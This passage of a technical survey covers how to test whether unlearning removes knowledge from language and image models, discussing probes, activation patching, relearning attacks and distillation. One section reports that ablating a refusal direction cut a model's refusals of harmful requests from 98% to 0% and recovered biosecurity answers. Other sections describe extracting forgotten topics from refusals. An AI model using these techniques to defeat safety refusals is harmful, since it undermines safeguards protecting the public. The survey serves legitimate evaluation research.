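One substitute is to teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then make it forget some of them, as Maini and colleagues did with TOFU's fictional authors. Building the reference then requires only a second round of fine-tuning on the remaining facts. Khan and colleagues trained their references on a single graphics card by adjusting about 0.1% of the parameters. This approach tests the unlearning method but not its effect on a particular person's data in a finished commercial model. Khan and colleagues caution that fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

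For a finished model, a tester can look for similar texts that it never saw, such as later articles from the same newspaper. These may be harder or easier to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. An older model that saw neither group can help estimate that difference. If $s$ is the average log-probability per token, $F$ the forgotten texts, $H$ the comparison texts, $u$ the unlearned model and $b$ the older one, the remaining advantage is

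$$\big[s_u(F)-s_u(H)\big]-\big[s_b(F)-s_b(H)\big]$$

Suppose the unlearned model scores −2.1 on the forgotten articles and −2.6 on the later ones, and the older model scores −2.9 and −3.0. The forgotten articles score 0.5 nats per token higher than the later ones in the unlearned model but only 0.1 higher in the older model, which leaves 0.4 nats per token that predictability doesn't explain. This difference is evidence of memory only if the gap would be the same in both models had neither memorized the forgotten articles. A newer model may have been trained on other accounts of the same events, which would also raise its score on those articles.

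The same calculation works with true and false answers in place of the two groups of articles. It is especially useful when a name hints at the answer, because the hint can also affect the older model.

### Checking the benchmark before the model

All these comparisons assume that the test can detect the knowledge. Khan and colleagues propose checking this before any unlearning. The original model must beat the retrained reference by at least 0.15 in accuracy on the forget set, and the two must be within 0.03 of each other on the retain set. With 100 questions, 0.15 is about three standard errors. The researchers call the threshold a design choice, and one combination of model and benchmark failed the check with a gap of 0.14.

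The scoring rule alone can decide whether a benchmark passes. When Khan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters, the gap was 0.18 on both MMBench and ScienceQA. When they removed the options from the prompt and accepted any generated answer with the right letter anywhere in it, the gap for the same models fell to 0.04 on MMBench and −0.01 on ScienceQA. A tester using the second rule would have concluded that the original models had never memorised the questions.

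As a control, the researchers applied the lenient rule to a model that had not been trained for the task and looked for a wrong letter instead of the right one. The model scored 0.84 with the wrong letter and 0.87 with the right one, so the rule was hardly measuring correctness.

Duplicates can also spoil the comparison. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats them with the options in different orders. A random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the supposedly ignorant reference model is trained on them too. Mistakes in the training code can have a similar effect. In one test, the correct code raised accuracy on the forget questions by 0.31 more than on other questions. Training too briefly reduced this difference to 0.02, and the program still finished without an error.

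Even a benchmark that passes may test something narrower than knowledge. When Khan and colleagues rotated the answer options, the gap for two of their three model families shrank from about 0.2 to between 0.05 and 0.11, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the position of the right answer. The researchers therefore trained LLaVA again with the options in several orders. They then looked at ScienceQA questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, and counted how many the models got right in every other order:

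| Training | Unlearned models | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Options in one order | 23% | 17% |
| Options in several orders | 25% | 6% |

The unlearned models recovered about a quarter of the answers in both cases, but only the second result is much above the reference's rate. Even that difference is fragile, because the second reference got 18 of its 100 questions wrong in the original order, so its 6% is a single question.

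### Scores that are too low

A forgotten answer can also stand out by scoring lower than it would under a model that never learned it. Kaleem's suppressed language models gave true birthplaces much lower scores than the never-taught model did, and the ESD calculation for images turned a positive gap negative. If the aim is to hide that the model ever learned something, such a low score is a failure because it reveals what someone removed. A test should therefore have both an upper and a lower limit, set by how much scores vary among retrained reference models.

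In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) identify the concepts erased from an image model by comparing its weights with those of the original model, rather than by using likelihoods. Their method, TRACER, finds the words whose internal representations best account for the difference between the two models. In tests with twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified the exact set of erased concepts in at least 94% of the models in every setting, and in all of the models in most settings. Some of the sets contained twenty concepts.

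The researchers ranked 1,000 candidate names by how much erasure had changed their membership-inference scores. When a single concept had been erased, this ranking put the right one first in 42% of cases for ESD, 60% for UCE and up to 80% for two other methods. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the scores strongly reflect the erasure. But erasure also changes the scores of concepts that weren't targeted. When ESD had erased five concepts, the top five candidates included on average only 4.8% of the erased ones.

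A language model's text alone can reveal the topic it was made to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied models that refuse forgotten questions or claim not to know the answer. A retrained model would guess more often, so unusual refusals about one person or company point to what was removed. The researchers assumed an outsider with examples of retained questions but no access to probabilities or weights. Across three benchmarks, their search identified the forgotten person or company in every run with one target, and recovered between 86% and 95% of the forgotten questions. Between 58% and 68% of the questions it proposed were in the forget set. The researchers used a language model to match questions by topic, so these percentages measure recovery of topics rather than exact wordings.

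Ordinary forgetting scores did not predict this exposure. On one benchmark, models treated with NPO gave answers that shared no words with the true ones, yet the search recovered 96.1% of the forgotten questions. The questions themselves can be sensitive. If a medical assistant refuses only when someone asks about a particular patient's HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that the patient received it.

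A likelihood may reveal much less to someone who doesn't have the forgotten answer. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues used 101 models to test whether they could pick out the one unlearned question among five, where chance is 20%. Choosing the question with the highest loss was right 19.8% of the time, and also scoring the model's own sampled answers was right 22.7% of the time. With access to the weights, the researchers reached 99% by comparing the size of the training gradients in different layers. Neither loss test scored the true answer, where Kaleem found the abnormally low values.

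## Can knowledge remain after the likelihood has fallen?

Many unlearning methods directly lower the likelihood of the forget set, so a low likelihood afterward can be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Suppose that 95% of models that lack some knowledge score low on a likelihood test, and only 10% of models that have it do. A low score then multiplies the odds that a model lacks the knowledge by 9.5. If training lowers the score whether or not it removes the knowledge, both kinds of model nearly always score low, and the factor falls to about 1.

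*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* gives such training an exact form. Let $q$ be the original model's distribution over pictures, $q_u$ the distribution of the pictures to forget, and $p$ the new model's distribution. One version of the problem is

$$\min_p\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_u\,\|\,p)\ge b$$

The new model should stay close to the original and at least a distance $b$ from the forgotten pictures. Writing out the second divergence turns the constraint into a ceiling on a likelihood score:

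$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_u}[\log p(x)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_u}[\log q_u(x)]-b$$

The best solution is proportional to $q-\alpha q_u$, where $\alpha$ sets how much of the forgotten distribution to subtract. Because the ceiling applies to an average, this solution can leave much of the content in place. For example, a model might be able to produce only a few pictures, including two churches with probabilities of 2% and 8% that count equally in the forget set. To lower their average log-likelihood by 10 nats, the formula reduces the first church's probability to almost zero but the second's only from 8% to about 6%. Judged by the average, the model would seem to have forgotten both churches thoroughly, but it would still draw the second more than three quarters as often as before.

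Another version limits $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[q_u(x)]$, which measures how typical the new model's pictures are of the concept. Its solution is proportional to $q\,e^{-\alpha q_u}$. Apart from a constant shared by all pictures, this lowers a picture's log-likelihood by $\alpha q_u(x)$, so typical churches become much less likely and unusual ones hardly change. The test result could therefore depend on which church photographs the tester chooses.

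Both solutions specify a distribution of outputs, but not what the network's weights contain. A network's outputs can change completely while very little changes inside it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* finds that adjusting only the final layer of a classifier can bring accuracy on a forgotten class close to zero while preserving accuracy on the others. The earlier layers still compute everything that distinguished the forgotten class.

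### Reading a model's activations

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for similar traces in language models. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probes succeeded after every unlearning method tested on Llama 8B.

To measure how much of this information came from the original model, they fitted one probe to the original model's activations $B$ and another to the unlearned model's activations $U$, and required the two to make the same predictions. If $Y$ records whether a text is in the forget set, the shared information is

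$$I_\cap = H(Y)-\min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\big[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B)+H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\big]$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand, and the other two terms are the probes' prediction losses. With equal numbers of forgotten and other texts, perfect prediction from both models would give 1 bit. These are the results for Llama on TOFU, where SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original:

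| Method | Forget quality | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The exact figures are doubtful. By definition, the shared information and the information removed by unlearning add up to what the original model's activations reveal, so their sum should be the same for every method. The published sums for Llama range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Still, the gap between gradient ascent and the retrained reference is too large for this discrepancy to explain easily.

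The forgotten authors' names, which appear in the questions, probably don't explain the probe's result, because a probe could also learn them with the retrained model, where the shared information was close to zero. The more serious limitation is that the probe detects whether a question belongs to the forget set, not whether the model retains the answer. A model might distinguish a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa from questions outside the forget set without retaining anything about her father's profession.

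The shared information helped predict which models' forgotten content could be recovered through further training. Its correlation with the success of this attack was between 0.60 and 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for Min-K%++, which uses only likelihoods.

A low probe score is weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on RMU-treated models, although suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge. Probes can only detect what the network computes for a given input, and the weights may hold facts that the input no longer activates.

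### Concept vectors in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights themselves. Each layer of a language model contains a component, the MLP, that adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the activations:

$$o=\sum_j m_j\,v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights, while the multipliers $m_j$ depend on the input. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, showing which tokens the vector makes more likely. For one vector, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

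The researchers searched Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B, each of which has about 352,000 such vectors. They used GPT-4 to help find vectors with a clear theme and checked the best candidates by hand. They then added noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers changed a lot for the vector's concept and little for five others. This left 285 concept vectors.

After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and several related methods, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their original versions. In Llama, the lists of their top 200 tokens also stayed almost the same. Yet the models' answers about the concepts no longer closely matched the original model's. For gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and DPO (a related form of preference training), the answers had BLEU scores between 0.12 and 0.19, where an answer identical to the original model's would score 1.

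The similarity is limited evidence, because fine-tuning often changes individual vectors very little. Vectors for concepts that nobody tried to remove might have been just as similar. The multipliers are better evidence. On questions about ten concepts, the average multiplier fell from 2.50 in the untreated Llama to 2.14 after GradDiff and 1.42 after DPO. If the vector were unchanged, these drops would reduce its contribution to the relevant logits by 14% and 43%, respectively. Prompts designed to recover forgotten content raised the multipliers to as much as 3.51 after GradDiff and 2.92 after DPO, above the untreated model's ordinary level. The unlearned models had therefore kept the vectors and could still activate them strongly.

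Damaging a concept vector directly had a more selective effect. In Llama, answers about the concept scored 0.53 on BLEU, while answers about other concepts scored 0.95. Each vector evidently matters for its concept, but much of the knowledge must be stored elsewhere.

### Moving activations from one model to another

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* combines a likelihood score with access to the model's internal activations. The test runs the same question and answer through the original model and the unlearned one. At one layer, it replaces the original model's activations with the unlearned model's, at the positions that predict the answer's key words. The original model's remaining layers then compute how likely those words are. If the true answer stays likely, the unlearned model's activations still contain something that these layers can turn into the answer.

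The test repeats this with activations from a retrained reference to find out how far the score falls when the knowledge is absent. If $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ are the two drops in average log-probability at layer $l$, the Unlearning Depth Score amounts to

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \min\{\max(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}},0),\;\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\}}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

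The sums include only layers where the retrained model's activations cause a drop of more than 0.05 nats. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the tested model's activations are no more useful than the retrained model's.

One example uses a question about an author of historical fiction and a model that preference training had taught to say it doesn't know. At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 nats per token, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299. The score over all layers was 0.209. The logit lens, a simpler method that reads each layer's activations with the final layer's weights, gave 0.801, which would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone. Unlearning had changed how the activations encoded the answer, so a fixed decoder did not detect it.

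Like Dorna and colleagues, the paper compared 30 models that had learned TOFU's facts with 30 that hadn't. The depth score separated them with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the truth ratio and 0.816 for plain probability. The best threshold for the depth score was 0.77. It then examined 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. An NPO model chosen for its good results on existing tests scored 0.875 out of 1 for resisting membership inference, but its depth score was only 0.619. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", the depth score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, titles and other facts.

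A weakness of the test is that the receiving model already contains the facts. An unlearned model might retain only a faint signal identifying an author, and that might be enough for the original model's later layers to produce the answer. Those layers would then recover information that the unlearned model could not use on its own.

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen et al., 2026) used a receiving model that could not fill such gaps. The study took activations from a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned all of TOFU and inserted them into one trained without the forget set. Given the preceding tokens, the receiving model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own and all of them with a single inserted activation vector. Insertion can work from an intermediate layer, at a depth that varies widely between tokens. This is more informative than success at the last layer, which is almost guaranteed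 because only the conversion to probabilities remains.

The activations came from a model that hadn't undergone unlearning. A stricter test would insert an unlearned model's activations into the model that lacks the knowledge. Success would show that the answer had survived unlearning, though the unlearned model's own later layers might still be unable to produce it.

### Removing refusal from an unlearned model

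If a model retains an answer but something blocks it, removing the block should restore the answer without teaching the model anything. Refusal is an obvious candidate. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction $r$ in the space of activations, and a tester can remove it from an activation $h$ by calculating

$$h'=h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

where $r$ has length 1.

In an August 2026 experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a researcher found a clean refusal direction in only one, a model unlearned with a variant of RMU. Removing the direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions didn't rise. The researcher then removed a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on text about the forgotten topic. Accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9%, 61%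 of the way back to the original model's 73.2%. A single direction can't encode hundreds of separate answers, so most of the information must still have been in the unlearned model.

Forced choice still overstated the recovery. When the model wrote out its reasoning for a sample of questions on which its choice had changed, the reasoning supported the right answer only 47% of the time. The figure was 60% even for answers that had been right throughout, so some of the incoherence was there before the direction was removed. Refusal did not explain this model's low score. The results for the other five models are inconclusive, because one no longer refused harmful requests, three wrote text too incoherent to judge, and in the plain RMU model, removing the direction only partly reduced refusal.

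### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Further training can reveal knowledge in the weights that probes miss, but it can also teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoid reteaching the answers they test by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others that nobody could infer from them, such as the dates of unrelated twentieth-century events. If a model retrained on some of the dates also gives the right dates for the other events, it must have had those dates already.

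They define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ is the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, the information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

If the treatment removed the knowledge, a different true answer would not have led to predictably different treated weights. A model that gives the true answer a very low likelihood can fail this condition as easily as one that gives it a high likelihood, as Kaleem's suppressed models did for true birthplaces.

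The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Deeb and Roger retrained each unlearned model on 628 of the questions it was meant to forget and tested it on another 157. The recovery rate was its accuracy divided by that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned during the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%.

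With four answer options, a model without the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, that is a recovery rate of about 36%. The observed rates are far above 36%. Retraining may also have repaired a broken answer format, but without the knowledge, a model that answers in the right format would still be guessing.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on random birth years of invented people. For these facts, however, the recovery rate remained high only for RMU and was below 35% for the other two methods. That is probably close to guessing, since a model that never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. This supports Khan and colleagues' caution about fine-tuned facts. TOFU consists entirely of such facts, so results on it may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for an ordinary model's knowledge.

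To check that their method could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger hid some deliberately. They taught a model birth years while keeping the upper half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the upper half. As in Kaleem's experiment, the facts therefore stayed in the lower layers. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years was 35% after unlearning, and retraining the model on other birth years brought it back to 83%. The method might still fail if each fact were hidden in a different place, because uncovering one would not uncover the rest. A failure to recover facts is therefore weaker evidence than a success.

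### Retraining erased image models

In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) retrained image models from which others had erased a concept. They used diffusion inversion to find seeds for a few pictures of the concept, then mixed these seeds to generate more training pictures. They trained a small set of additional weights on the pictures and tested the model with ordinary prompts.

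Of the prompts that produced nudity in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the table shows the percentage for which a detector found nudity in the results. FID measures how far a model's pictures in general are from real photographs, so lower is better. The original model scored 17. MACE is an erasure method that adds small sets of weights to the network.

| Erasure method | Nudity before retraining (%) | Nudity after (%) | FID before | FID after |
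|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20 | 68 | 18 | 23 |
| UCE | 22 | 37 | 17 | 19 |
| MACE | 9 | 25 | 18 | 23 |
| EraseDiff | 0 | 7 | 233 | 59 |
| Scissorhands | 0 | 0 | 129 | 118 |

Polowczyk and colleagues call erasure short-term forgetting if it can be reversed quickly and long-term forgetting if it is harder to reverse. The two methods that best resisted reversal had also ruined the model's other pictures, so general damage may explain much of their resistance. UCE and ESD started from similar rates, but ESD's rate rose much more. In Lu and colleagues' tests with learned words, it was easier to recover objects from UCE's models than from ESD's. The two studies tested different concepts, but their opposite results suggest that one recovery test can't rank erasure methods in general.

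These results are also harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's, because the training pictures show the same concept that is being tested. A model that had never learned the concept would learn some of it from those pictures. An image version of Deeb and Roger's design would erase churches and parachutes together, retrain the model on churches alone and check whether it also recovered parachutes.

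### Identical outputs and different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what knowledge remains in a model when its outputs are as good as unlearning could make them. They trained a small language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The second model was their example of real ignorance, because the unwanted data, Korean, was filtered out before training.

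They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the divergence was close to zero. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. They saw the same pattern in arithmetic models, where multiplication and division were the skills to forget.

For comparison, a model with random weights was trained to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, but only the first had learned Korean before.

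This limits every test based on outputs. Conditional likelihood, token rank, the truth ratio, PrivLeak and repeated sampling all depend only on the probabilities a model gives to tokens, so two models that give the same probabilities on the tested prompts will get the same results, apart from sampling noise. Comparisons with a retrained reference have the same limit, because the imitator would match it. A better scoring formula would not help, but different prompts might, because the imitation covered only text like that used in training.

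Relearning speed is also ambiguous evidence of retained knowledge. The bilingual model had been trained on twice as many tokens as the English-only one, so it might have learned any new language faster. Training both on a third language would show how much of the advantage was specific to Korean. Faster learning doesn't show that the model had kept particular Korean facts either, because retaining general features of the language could be enough to speed up learning.

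The result for random weights suggests a way to make unlearning more durable. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh model on the suppressed model's outputs. The fresh model learned the desired behaviour but was much slower to regain the unwanted ability. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

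$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace. At its strongest setting, this was as resistant to relearning as training on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

Comparing the bilingual imitator with the filtered model also shows how little a likelihood can reveal in this situation. Lee and colleagues measured Korean ability by the average negative log-likelihood of 500,000 held-out tokens. Because the imitator had learned to copy the filtered model's predictions on Korean, the two models should score almost the same before relearning begins. Their scores diverge only during relearning.

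Filtering a real training set excludes material less reliably than leaving out one of two languages. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced explicit pictures after explicit images were filtered from its training data, so filtered models also need testing before anyone uses them as examples of models that lack the knowledge.
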